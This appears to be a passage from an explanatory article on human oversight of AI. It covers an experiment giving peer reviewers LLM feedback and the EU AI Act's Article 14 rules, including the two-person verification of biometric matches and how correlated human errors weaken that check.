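*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment at the next year's conference. Reviewers wrote their reviews first, and some then received comments generated by a language model, for example pointing out vague criticisms. Of those who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The comments had no detectable effect on which papers the conference accepted. Using a model to comment on clarity should pose less risk to independence than using one to supply the criticisms, although thousands of reviewers who follow the same advice on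 style may still come to sound alike.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, courts, hiring and medicine. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people should also stay aware of automation bias.

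Among high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches a database for faces captured by a street camera. An organization may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where governments are most likely to use such systems, if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

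Under the rule, the two people check separately, but both know that the AI has proposed a match, because that is what they have to verify. Suppose each of them would accept a false match 28% of the time, the rate at which Kokje's participants shared the AI's mistakes when they saw its answer from the start. If they err independently, both will accept a false match 8% of the time. If the same faces fool them both, the second check adds nothing and the rate stays at 28%.

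The example is only a rough guide, because Kokje's participants were members of the public doing one-to-one comparisons. The two-person rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as those at passport gates.

An official who wanted a stronger second check could mix false candidates in with the system's proposed match and ask each person to pick out the right face or say that it is missing. Article 14 does not require this. The Act's introductory text suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

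The Act originally required these rules to apply to biometric identification from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Unless that postponement became law, the two-person rule has applied since August 2026.
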